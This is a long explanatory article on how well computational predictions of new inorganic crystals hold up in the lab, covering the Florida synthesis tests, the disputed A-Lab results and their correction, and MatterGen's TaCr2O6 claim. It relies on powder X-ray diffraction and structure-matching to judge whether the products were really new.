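In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, published in November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 three-element compounds that databases listed on or close to the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle. They then identified the products by powder X-ray diffraction, which measures the angles and strengths at which a powder scatters X-rays, and fitted model structures to the results.

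| Result | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Ordered structure predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Ordered structure with a higher predicted energy | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Other disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds or phases | 11 |
| Not identified | 4 |

Three of the six compounds in the first row were entirely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. However, GdPt₂Ge formed the structure predicted by the Alexandria database, not the one in OQMD, from which the team had taken the target. A fourth compound, YAl₃Cu₂, had a new composition, but chemists already knew its structure type from a similar compound of the same elements. The other two were already known.

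One of the two compounds in the second row was also known. The other, YCoSi₃, appeared in a 1974 paper that did not give its structure, so Di Gianluca and colleagues were the first to report one. The structure they reported differed from the predicted one, although the calculated energies of the two were only 8 meV per atom apart.

Three of the eight compounds that formed were already in the literature. The team had tried to exclude known compounds when it chose the targets, but relied mainly on the databases' own labels. The Materials Project listed YSnCu as theoretical even though it was in the ICSD. The earlier papers were found only in a more thorough search after the experiments.

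Hf₂MoIr is one of the ten disordered cases. In the predicted crystal, molybdenum and iridium occupy separate sites, which would produce an extra line in the diffraction pattern at 23.6°. The line was missing even after a week at 1,000 °C, so the two metals had mixed. The test doesn't always work. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that ordering them would produce a line at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest one. The team could not tell order from disorder in two compounds of aluminium, iron and cobalt, or in a third of aluminium, manganese and gold. The first row could therefore include as many as nine successes.

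Disorder doesn't explain the 11 samples that split into other compounds or phases. The hull may have lacked a competing compound, the calculated energies may have been wrong, or temperature may have determined the outcome. The databases also often conflict. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

Jakob's disorder model did well on these compounds. It gave 14 of the 34 targets a probability of disorder above 50%. None of the 14 formed as predicted, and nine formed a disordered version of the predicted structure.

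Di Gianluca and colleagues then combined three conditions: a disorder probability below 20%, an energy below the OQMD hull, and no sign in a further calculation that small movements of the atoms would turn the structure into a different one. Eight of the 11 targets that met all three conditions formed, and none of the 23 that failed at least one did. The conditions separated the targets well, but the team identified them from the same 34 compounds, so the success rate on new targets could be lower.

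The results also suggest that such filters may favour compounds with a precedent. Before making anything, the team had screened eight of its targets for a low probability of disorder. Five formed. Three were already known, a fourth had a composition already on record, and the fifth was YAl₃Cu₂. All three entirely new compounds came from the other 26 targets.

None of the 34 came from GNoME's list, so 3 out of 34 is not an estimate of GNoME's success rate. The test is still relevant because GNoME and the databases use the same kind of calculation, on ordered cells at absolute zero, so the same failures should occur. GNoME might do worse, since more of its entries have four or more elements and the disorder model flags a larger share of them. But the Florida team tried only compounds suited to arc melting, and another method might have produced some of the ones that failed.

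*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that did draw on GNoME. The team used a model to select promising compounds from GNoME, the Materials Project and Alexandria, and made 7 of 16 targets in three days. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, six of the seven had been reported before. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, announced a much higher success rate, which other chemists dispute.

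### Why an earlier search did much better

A 2014 search had far better results. In *Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds*, Gautier, Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied compounds with one atom each of three elements and a total of 18 outer electrons. Chemists had reported 83 of the 483 possible combinations. Gautier and colleagues calculated that 54 of the other 400 should be stable. They made 15 of these, all with the predicted structure.

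Di Gianluca and colleagues put the success rate at 15 out of 16, because one compound predicted to be stable, AlNiP, did not form. A stricter count would be 15 out of 17, since Gautier and colleagues also failed to make InNiBi, which they describe as very weakly stable. They also tried nine compounds they had predicted to be unstable, and none formed. These failures make the result more convincing, because they show that the calculation separated the two groups and that the laboratory could not make just anything it tried.

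Gautier and colleagues also used DFT calculations at absolute zero, so the method alone can't explain the difference. They worked within one well-understood chemical family, compared about 40 possible structures for each composition, and checked whether small movements of the atoms would make the best one unstable. They also tested the procedure on 44 known compounds, and it gave the right structure for all of them.

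They also concentrated on the two most common structure types and passed over many compounds that were toxic or only weakly stable. The six they obtained in pure form were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the median margin of the eight that formed in Florida. A larger margin leaves more room for errors in the energies and for the effects of temperature. Disorder was also less likely according to Jakob's model, which gives 10 of the 15 compounds a probability below 20%.

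The two success rates measure slightly different things. Nine of Gautier's 15 compounds formed only as part of a mixture but still counted as successes. Di Gianluca and colleagues required the target to be the largest part of the sample. Their targets also came from many chemical systems, whereas Gautier's came from a single family.

Other searches that built their own hulls did worse. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one on sulphides and selenides in which none of 15 candidates formed, and another on oxides that found new compounds in only one of six systems, none of them the predicted compounds. Careful calculation in a narrow field therefore does not guarantee that predicted compounds will form. Choosing a family with distinct elements and large stability margins probably mattered at least as much.

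## The A-Lab and the identification of what was made

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic compounds from powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days from a list of 58 predicted ones, a success rate of 71%. Merchant and Cubuk of the GNoME project were among the co-authors. Within four months, a group of chemists concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026, and the paper now counts 36 successes out of 57 and no longer presents the compounds as new to science.

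Unlike most of GNoME's crystals, the A-Lab's products existed as powders that researchers could measure. The dispute is about which compounds the powders contained.

### From target to powder

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes how the team chose its targets. The team started with compounds that the Materials Project marked as theoretical, meaning they were not in the ICSD, and kept those on the convex hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. It then removed compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, and calculations predicted that 146 of them would be stable in air. From these 146, the team picked targets with readily available ingredients.

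For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. Software then estimated which compounds the sample contained and how much of each. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the search for a recipe ended. Otherwise, an algorithm used the reactions observed so far to choose the next recipe. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in all, or about 21 a day.

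The loop worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, as Szymanski and colleagues describe in the paper's supplement. The first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they produced calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. Combining these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The algorithm searched for ingredients that might avoid this pair. One set formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 meV per atom when it reacted with calcium oxide. At 1,000 °C, this recipe gave a sample that was 75% target.

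### Powder diffraction and Rietveld refinement

The atoms in a crystal lie in parallel layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Chemists usually quote 2θ, the angle by which the beam changes direction. With the common laboratory wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, layers 4.2 ångströms apart produce a line at about 21°, and layers 2.1 ångströms apart produce one at about 43°.

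A powder contains tiny crystals in every orientation, so one scan records all the lines as peaks on a graph. Their positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly, so elements with similar numbers of electrons are hard to tell apart. In a mixture, each compound (or phase) adds its own peaks, and these can overlap.

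Rietveld refinement fits a model to the whole graph. A chemist enters a crystal structure for each phase that might be present. A program calculates the pattern these phases would produce, then adjusts the cell dimensions, the amount of each phase and the widths of the lines to match the measured pattern as closely as possible. The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is

R_wp = √[ Σ w(y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w·y_obs² ]

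where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w is a weight, normally 1/y_obs. A lower value means a closer fit. But the program fits only the phases it is given, and a low value doesn't rule out a different set of phases that would fit equally well.

R_wp can also hide the most important error. Suppose a strong line reaches 10,000 counts and the model gives 9,900. This adds 100²/10,000 = 1 to the sum in the numerator. Now suppose the model predicts a weak line 10 counts above a background of 100, but the scan shows only the background. This also adds 10²/100 = 1. The first error is trivial, but the second may mean that the atoms are not arranged as the model assumes. Leeman, Liu and colleagues therefore argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that no value of R_wp can show by itself that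 a model is even roughly right.

The A-Lab's software relied heavily on this number. A neural network first picked out the likely phases, and a second program did the refinement. According to the supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program to reduce R_wp in as few steps as possible. They used eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested the program on three mixtures of two other compounds, which was little preparation for targets that spanned 33 elements.

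The program could also change a cell's dimensions by up to 10%. Some adjustment was necessary because DFT overestimates cell volumes by about 4% on average and the team's correction removed only part of the error. But the cells of related compounds can differ by much less. Those of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, differ in length by only 1%.

### Why a good fit is not enough

If a new compound and a known one would produce nearly the same pattern, a close match with the new one doesn't favor it over the known one. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that a chemist who claims a new compound must also test the alternatives, including leftover ingredients, simpler compounds of the same elements and known relatives of the target. There is no need to propose a new compound if known ones explain the pattern.

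The A-Lab's neural network included known phases as candidates alongside each target, but Leeman and colleagues found that the work lacked a comparison between the predicted ordered crystals and known disordered versions of them.

In the predicted crystal of one target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, tin and antimony occupy separate sites. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so this ordered crystal should produce almost the same X-ray diffraction pattern as a disordered one that chemists reported in the 1980s. Leeman's team fitted the A-Lab's pattern well with the disordered compound and some tin oxide. Four other targets belong to the same family, which is related to the pigment Naples yellow. The ancient Egyptians used variants of that pigment.

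Extra parameters can improve a fit without making the model more correct. A cubic cell has one adjustable length, whereas the least symmetrical type of cell has three lengths and three angles. A cubic cell is a special case of that type, so the less symmetrical model can always fit at least as well, even if the crystal is cubic. The predicted structure of CaGd₂Zr(GaO₃)₄ has the least symmetrical type of cell, but a known cubic garnet with almost the same composition matches the main lines. Leeman and colleagues recommend choosing the more symmetrical model when the two fits are similar.

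The A-Lab's data sometimes lack the decisive measurement. If magnesium and copper were ordered in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the diffraction pattern would have an extra line at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

### The re-examination

Robert Palgrave, the University College London chemist who also criticised GNoME, raised concerns on X about the paper soon after it appeared. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, then suggested a fuller analysis. Their team examined the 41 announced products and two more that the Berkeley researchers had made by regrinding or reheating samples themselves. The team published its results in *PRX Energy* on 7 March 2024.

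According to Leeman and colleagues, the target made up less than half of the sample in seven of the 43 cases. In the other 36, they looked for four errors:

| Error | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong lines | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was known | 24 |
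| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

Of the 36 compounds, 35 had at least one error, and many had more than one. Based on the third error, the team concluded that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the target for which the loop had found a better route. Leeman's team was convinced the A-Lab had made it, and was willing to accept two others, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, despite poor fits. That gives a success rate of 5% (3 of 58). However, other chemists had reported all three compounds between 2021 and 2023, so none of them was new.

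Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements by tracing the published graphs, which gave them poorer data than the originals, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. For many compounds, including most of the 18 phosphates, they found known phases with matching lines but did not publish a full refinement. Their evidence that a sample contained only known compounds is therefore stronger for some samples than for others. It is safer to conclude that the A-Lab paper did not establish any new compound than that no sample contained one. That is still enough to reject the original claim, because the burden of proof is on whoever announces a discovery.

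### Mg₃NiO₄ in detail

Mg₃NiO₄ is a useful test case because ordered and disordered versions should be easy to tell apart. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they mix in any proportion. Chemists have studied these mixtures as catalysts for years. In the predicted compound, nickel and magnesium occupy separate sites. The A-Lab did not obtain this target on its own, but the Berkeley researchers counted it as a success after regrinding and reheating the sample.

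Some layers in the cell are 4.2 ångströms apart, with another layer halfway between them. At 21.1°, X-rays scattered by the halfway layers are exactly out of step with those scattered by the others. In a random mixture, every layer has the same average composition, so the waves cancel and no line appears. In the predicted crystal, layers that are half nickel alternate with layers that contain only magnesium. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so the layers with nickel scatter X-rays more strongly, the cancellation is incomplete, and a line should appear.

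Leeman and colleagues found no such line in the published pattern. They also noticed that the structure file supplied with the paper described a crystal with magnesium and nickel mixed at random, instead of the predicted structure. The random crystal fits the pattern because it doesn't produce the line.

The size of the cell gives an estimate of the composition. In mixtures like this one, the cell length changes roughly in proportion to the amount of each ingredient. Pure magnesium oxide has a cell length of 4.2140 ångströms, pure nickel oxide 4.1718, and the A-Lab's product 4.2031. The share of nickel is therefore about

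(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 0.26

The target has one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, a share of 0.25. The sample thus had the intended composition and the basic salt structure, but lacked the ordered arrangement that would have made it a new compound. A different recipe might still produce the ordered version.

### Mixtures of known compounds

For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's fit left several clear diffraction lines unexplained. Leeman's team accounted for all the obvious ones with four known phases: 44% barium tin oxide by weight, 21% disordered BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, and leftover tin oxide and zirconium oxide. Doubling the formula of the disordered compound gives Ba₂SnZrO₆, the target's composition. So the sample may have contained a disordered version of the target, but it would have made up only about a fifth of the powder.

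The A-Lab's fit for K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ missed the lines of chromium oxide in the X-ray pattern. Leeman's team explained the pattern with chromium oxide and a known titanium phosphate that has the same structure as the target. If some of the chromium remained as oxide, the main phase must contain less chromium than planned, and perhaps none. X-rays distinguish titanium from chromium poorly because the two differ by only two electrons.

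Measuring the elements in individual grains could help answer such questions. Several chemical societies require composition data for newly reported compounds. An average over the whole sample wouldn't be enough, because a mixture of unreacted ingredients has the same average composition as the target.

### The first reply

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

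Nobody expects a first automated system to match an expert, so that is a fair defence of the experiment. But it is a weak defence of the result, because a claim to have made a compound has to be right whether a person or a machine does the analysis. Ceder's group later argued that the system quickly proves that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues rejected this too, because they thought the data could support the opposite conclusion in at least 40 of the 43 cases.

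Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was on neither team, told Chemistry World that the approach was interesting and deserved publication in a leading journal. But she agreed with the main criticism, that the software had treated a change in composition as a new compound even where one element had replaced some of another in a known structure. She thought a knowledgeable human would have to check such results until software could handle these cases.

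### The correction

*Nature* published the correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty. They say they meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel" and now refers to "inorganic materials".

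This account of what they meant is hard to reconcile with the original text. Szymanski and colleagues had written that all the targets were new to the laboratory. They then made a separate claim about science as a whole, that to the best of their knowledge no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58.

The researchers also refitted the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. They upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive, because known phases could produce similar patterns. They removed one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. That is how 41 out of 58 became 36 out of 57:

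| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds made by the A-Lab | 41 of 58 (71%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Success rate with two more made by hand | 74% | 67% |
| Earlier reports of the targets | None known for 52 of 58 | Same or closely related compositions for many |

The new analysis is much better evidence than the old one. For each pattern, Szymanski and colleagues checked whether any known phase other than the target could explain the lines, and compared the quality of the fits. They also allowed for impurities and used cell sizes to estimate the composition of suspected mixtures. This is close to the test Leeman's team had asked for. Szymanski's team reports that a satisfactory fit required the target in all 36 cases.

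They caution that this doesn't mean the samples were pure, and that many contained prominent by-products. The new test thus shows that the target is present, which is a lower standard than the A-Lab's own rule that the target should make up more than half of the sample. In PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers, the corrected article still has a one-line summary that mentions 41 novel compounds, as the old claim did.

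### How the two counts can differ so much

The critics counted three successes and the authors counted 36, partly because they used different criteria. The corrected paper accepts a compound with the target's composition and basic crystal structure, whether it is ordered or partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues also require the predicted order. Both sides agree that the metals in Mg₃NiO₄ were disordered, so it fails by Leeman and colleagues' rule, but the corrected paper still lists it as one of the two compounds made by hand.

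The definition of a target also affects what the manual analysis can show. When Szymanski and colleagues compare the target with other known phases, a disordered version can count as the target, even if chemists have known it for decades. A good fit may therefore require the target even when the material is not new. For example, Leeman's own fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ required a disordered compound with the target's composition.

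Leeman's list of errors roughly shows how much of the disagreement comes from this rule. Sixteen of the 36 compounds on the list had no serious problem with the fit, and the main complaint was that the predicted order was missing or unproven. Most of these could count as successes under the corrected paper's rule, although Leeman's team also doubted whether three of them contained the intended calcium. Another 18 had very poor fits, so the disagreement over them is about evidence as well as definitions. The new manual fits may have resolved many of those cases, but the critics' paper came out almost two years before the correction and so does not cover them. Leeman and colleagues do not appear to have published a response since.

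The choice of rule would matter just as much in the Florida experiment, where counting disordered versions of the predicted structures as successes would raise the success rate from 18% to 47%.

The better rule depends on what the experiment is meant to test. The broader rule is reasonable for testing the robots and the recipe models. The A-Lab had no recipes for these targets in its training data, and mixing the right elements into the right basic structure is an accomplishment, even if someone else has done it before. In the corrected count, 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes that the models had proposed by analogy with published ones.

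The broader rule is too generous as a test of the predictions. The calculations concerned ordered crystals, and a disordered product doesn't confirm that the ordered one is stable. Disorder can also matter in use, because it affects how oxides conduct electricity and respond to magnetic fields. A claim to have discovered an ordered compound holds only if the order is real, and powder X-ray diffraction could not establish that for many of the A-Lab's products. Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish metals that look alike in X-ray diffraction. Single-crystal X-ray diffraction usually gives a more reliable structure, but requires growing the crystals first.

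## MatterGen and automatic checks for novelty

Chemists examined the A-Lab's products one at a time, but a generative model can propose millions of crystals, too many to examine this way, so researchers leave the novelty check to a program. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) checked the proposals of MatterGen, a Microsoft system, with a program they designed to recognise disordered compounds. They made one of the proposals, TaCr₂O₆, in the laboratory and presented it as a new material, but it was very close to an oxide that chemists had described in 1971.

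### The stable, unique and new rate

MatterGen is a diffusion model, which Microsoft's announcement compares to the systems that turn random pixels into a picture. It starts with random atoms in a random cell and adjusts the elements, their positions and the cell's shape in small steps until they form a plausible crystal. It learned from 607,683 calculated crystals in the Materials Project and Alexandria databases, each with at most 20 atoms per cell. Extra training can steer it toward a property such as strong magnetism.

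Researchers usually summarise a crystal generator's output as the share of candidates that are stable, unique and new. Zeni and colleagues defined these terms as follows:

- A stable candidate has a DFT energy no more than 100 meV per atom above the convex hull.
- A unique candidate matches no other candidate generated by the same method.
- A new candidate matches nothing in a reference database of 850,384 ordered and 117,652 disordered crystals.

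About 39% of MatterGen's candidates met all three conditions, but this figure depends heavily on the definitions. Of 1,024 candidates, 75% were within 100 meV of the hull and only 3% were below it. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that the 100 meV limit was too loose. The team replied that only 8% of the training crystals were on the hull, so 3% was to be expected, and that a strict limit would have excluded the compound they made. The share of unique candidates also falls as the model generates more, from 100% of the first 1,000 to 52% of 10 million.

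MatterGen's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, gives a single command that computes all three measures. By default, the command estimates energies with a neural network instead of DFT.

### What a structure matcher compares

The standard matching program is part of pymatgen, a Python library for materials research. It compares two crystals with the same formula in roughly these steps:

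1. It reduces each crystal to its smallest repeating cell and scales the two cells to the same volume.
2. It looks for a way to line up the cells so that their edges and angles agree within a tolerance (20% and 5° in the settings that Zeni's team tried).
3. It checks whether each atom in one crystal lies close to an atom of the same element in the other.

The first two steps deal with differences in the description of a crystal, not in the crystal itself. Someone can describe the same crystal with a doubled cell, or with the axes turned by 90°, and a search of the listed numbers would miss the match. The program undoes the doubling and tries other axes.

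The standard matcher can't reduce a cell that is larger only because its atoms have been artificially ordered. MatterGen's candidate Mn₅Fe₃O₈, for example, has manganese and iron on separate sites in a cell about twice as long as it is wide. If the two metals mixed at random, the crystal would probably be ordinary rock salt with a cell half as long. The matcher treats manganese and iron as different everywhere, so it finds no match. It can also count several orderings of one alloy as several new crystals.

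The first MatterGen preprint (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) counted a crystal as new if it was absent from a database of ordered structures. A referee wrote that this was "certainly not enough" and cited Leeman's criticism of the A-Lab. In response, the team added disordered crystals to the database and wrote a matcher that was more willing to treat two structures as the same.

When the standard comparison fails, the new matcher asks which elements could replace each other. Two elements qualify if their electronegativities (how strongly they attract electrons) differ by no more than 1 and their atomic radii by less than 30%. The program then mixes those elements on their shared sites and compares the crystals again. This lowered all the novelty figures:

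| Measure | Standard matcher | Disorder-aware matcher |
|---|---|---|
| New, among 1 million candidates | 68% | 61% |
| Stable, unique and new | 44% | 39% |
| Stable, unique and new candidates in a search for strong magnets | 248 | 59 |
| The same, also avoiding elements with supply risks | 107 | 49 |

The overall rate fell by only a few points, but the search for magnets lost three quarters of its discoveries. An average across the periodic table can therefore hide a large error in the family of materials a chemist is studying. Artificial ordering is probably most common in magnets because they often combine metals that mix easily, such as iron and cobalt.

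In the team's own test, the new matcher correctly linked all 24,256 ordered crystals to the 1,196 disordered alloys the team had derived them from. But each ordered crystal had been built to represent its parent alloy, so the test shows little about how well the matcher works when the proportions of the elements differ.

A matcher also can't find a compound that is missing from its database. MatterGen proposed Cr₂MoO₆, which passed the novelty check, and the team tried to make it. A referee then pointed out that other chemists had made it at high pressure and published the result in 1978. The ICSD did not contain it, so the reference database didn't either.

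### The showcase compound

Cr₂MoO₆ was one of four finalists in a search for materials with a chosen bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. Zeni and colleagues generated 32,768 candidates and kept the 7,919 that contained oxygen. Of these, 2,196 passed a first stability check. Removing duplicates and known crystals left 551, and further stability calculations left 75. Experts chose four that seemed practical to make.

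Only TaCr₂O₆ succeeded. MatterGen had placed tantalum and chromium on separate sites, but the X-ray pattern showed that they were mixed. The team described the product as a disordered version of the predicted structure and called it novel in its reply to the referees.

The target was a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa). The team estimated the product's modulus by pressing a fine tip into the sample and combining the result with a calculated quantity. Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, with a maximum of 169. The paper's claim to be within 20% of the target relies on the maximum, since the average is 21% below the target. The team argued that the sample was probably porous, which would have lowered the readings.

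### The 1971 compound

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, re-examined the X-ray data that the MatterGen team had released. Juelsholt identified the product as a chromium-rich version of TaCrO₄, in which tantalum and chromium randomly share the same sites. Massard and colleagues reported TaCrO₄ in 1971, and Astrov and colleagues published its structure in 1972.

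Both crystals have the structure of rutile, a common titanium mineral. Their cells differ by less than 0.1% in width and 0.6% in height. The oxygen atoms also nearly coincide once one crystal is turned by 90°. Before the turn, they seem to be in different places because the elongated groups of atoms around each metal atom point in different directions. Measured in fractions of the cell's edges, an oxygen atom listed at (0.197, 0.197, 0.5) in the MatterGen structure then corresponds to one at (0.205, 0.205, 0.5) in the 1972 structure. The 0.008 difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the positions.

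Juelsholt also found an error in the original Rietveld refinement, the fit of a model structure to the X-ray pattern. Atoms always vibrate, which weakens the diffraction lines, especially at large angles. The MatterGen team's model set this vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. Because tantalum has 73 electrons and chromium has 24, a fit can partly compensate for the missing vibration by changing the amount of tantalum, which distorts the estimated composition.

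The refit started from the 1972 structure and allowed the atoms to vibrate:

| | Original fit | Juelsholt's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (lower is closer) | 3.596 | 1.508 |
| Main compound | Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ | Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |

The original formula is TaCr₂O₆ divided by three. TaCrO₄ divided by two is Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂, so the refitted composition is closer to the known compound than to MatterGen's prediction.

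The lower chi-squared is weaker evidence than it appears, because Juelsholt also added a correction for the instrument, and extra adjustments can improve any fit. Juelsholt acknowledges that this correction may be the wrong one, that the new composition could be inaccurate, and that someone should remeasure the sample. But the composition depended little on the assumed vibration. With a tenth of the fitted vibration, the share of tantalum fell only from 0.43 to 0.41.

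The recipe gives the refit some further support. The MatterGen team mixed one tantalum atom with every two chromium atoms. If a tenth of the product's weight is chromium oxide and no metal evaporated in the furnace, the rest must contain less chromium than the recipe, at about Ta₀.₄₀Cr₀.₆₀O₂, which is close to the refit. With only 2% chromium oxide, it would be Ta₀.₃₄Cr₀.₆₆O₂. The main disagreement is about how much chromium oxide the sample contains, and a new measurement could settle it.

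One of the paper's referees had nearly identified the problem by asking about electric charge. In oxides, tantalum normally has a charge of +5 and chromium +3. Those charges balance the oxygen in TaCrO₄ exactly, but TaCr₂O₆ needs half of its chromium at +4, which is uncommon. The team measured the surface of the sample and found both +3 and +4 chromium. This does not rule out the refitted composition, which also needs some chromium at +4, about a quarter of the total.

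### Why the check missed it

Juelsholt's subtitle, which states that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", is only loosely true. The disordered structure from 1972 was in the reference database that the team used to check novelty, but not in the training data, which contained only ordered crystals. The training data did include close precedents for MatterGen's proposal. Three were ordered versions of TaCrO₄, which look like rutile if the difference between the metals is ignored. Another was Ta₂CrO₆, which the Materials Project lists as a confirmed rutile compound, wrongly according to Juelsholt. Swapping its two metals gives TaCr₂O₆, the formula MatterGen proposed.

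The novelty check had access to that entry. Juelsholt suggests that MatterGen has trouble with different choices of cell and axes. The rotated oxygen atoms could well mislead a person comparing two drawings, but a matcher that tries other axes should handle them.

A more likely cause is a rule that the program compares a candidate with a disordered crystal only if the proportion of each element agrees to within 10%. Tantalum makes up 11.1% of the atoms in TaCr₂O₆ and 16.7% in the known compound, TaCrO₄, while chromium makes up 22.2% and 16.7%. Both shares in TaCr₂O₆ differ by a third from those in the known compound. If the limit means a tenth of each element's share, as the team's example suggests, the program never compared the two structures.

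In that case, the matcher worked as designed. Zeni's team considered it an open question whether crystals with different proportions of the same mixing elements are distinct materials, and chose to count them as distinct. They also warned that some of MatterGen's candidates could be alloys that differ only in the proportions of their elements.

The X-ray analysis gave the team a second chance to notice the match. The team tried eight alternative structures, including a disordered TaCrO₄ with a different symmetry and a disordered rutile Ta₂CrO₆. It did not try disordered TaCrO₄ with the rutile structure, the compound Juelsholt identified.

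### Whether TaCr₂O₆ could still count as new

Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported the exact composition. But chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium oxides form rutile crystals over a continuous range, from pure chromium oxide to about 65% tantalum on the metal sites. Any program could produce endless "new" compounds by picking unlisted compositions in that range. Juelsholt would accept one as a discovery only if nobody had considered the mixture before, or if the exact composition gave it a valuable property.

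The known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than the 169 GPa measured for MatterGen's. Juelsholt concludes that MatterGen failed to find the best composition. This criticism is less convincing than the rest, because the team had asked for 200 GPa, not the highest possible value, and a porous sample may have lowered the measurement. Still, the results do not demonstrate a gain over the older compound.

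The MatterGen team does not appear to have published a reply. Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing, but had presented the finding in a public talk, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025). Juelsholt praises the team for releasing the data needed to repeat the fit. Juelsholt found no known compounds among MatterGen's other published candidates except some iron-based oxides, which the team itself had described as probable orderings of disordered rock salt.

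MatterGen also has better evidence in its favor than TaCr₂O₆. In a run of 10 million candidates, it reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally known ordered crystals that were missing from its training data. These are not discoveries, but they show that some of the materials it proposes can exist.

### Comparison with simple ion exchange

The stable, unique and new rate also needs a baseline. Szymanski (also first author of the A-Lab paper) and Bartel compared four generators with two simple methods in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025). The first method, ion exchange, swaps elements in known stable crystals for similar ones, much as GNoME did. The second puts random elements into known structure types and keeps formulas whose charges can balance.

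For each method, Szymanski and Bartel collected 500 crystals that were absent from the Materials Project and calculated their energies. They counted a crystal as stable only if it was on or below the hull:

| Method | New | Stable, among the new ones | New structure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Random elements in known structures | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
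| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 8.2% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the yield per crystal generated, about 6.7% for ion exchange and 2.8% for MatterGen. This version of MatterGen was trained on a small dataset to match the other generators' training data. With its full training data, 5.4% of its new crystals were stable, still well below 9.2%.

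Ion exchange can never produce a new type of structure, but MatterGen and CDVAE sometimes do. None of the new types in this test was stable, though MatterGen produced only about 36 of them. Generators also did better than ion exchange on some targeted searches. When the goal was a band gap (an energy that determines how a material absorbs light and conducts electricity) near 3 eV, FTCP came within 0.5 eV in 61% of cases and ion exchange in 37%.

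The MatterGen paper had already included a similar comparison. Under the paper's looser definition of stability, MatterGen did better than element substitution in every group of chemical systems tested. When the count included only crystals on the hull, substitution did as well or better for compounds of three or four elements, and MatterGen did better for compounds of five.

Even an unfamiliar structure type may be a small change to a known one. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) examined MatterGen crystals that matched no training crystal, even with elements swapped. One was a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together. Older search methods might have found both.

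Szymanski and Bartel used the standard matcher and compared only crystals with the same composition, so artificial orderings could count as new for every method in their table.

### Tracing ordered crystals to disordered parents

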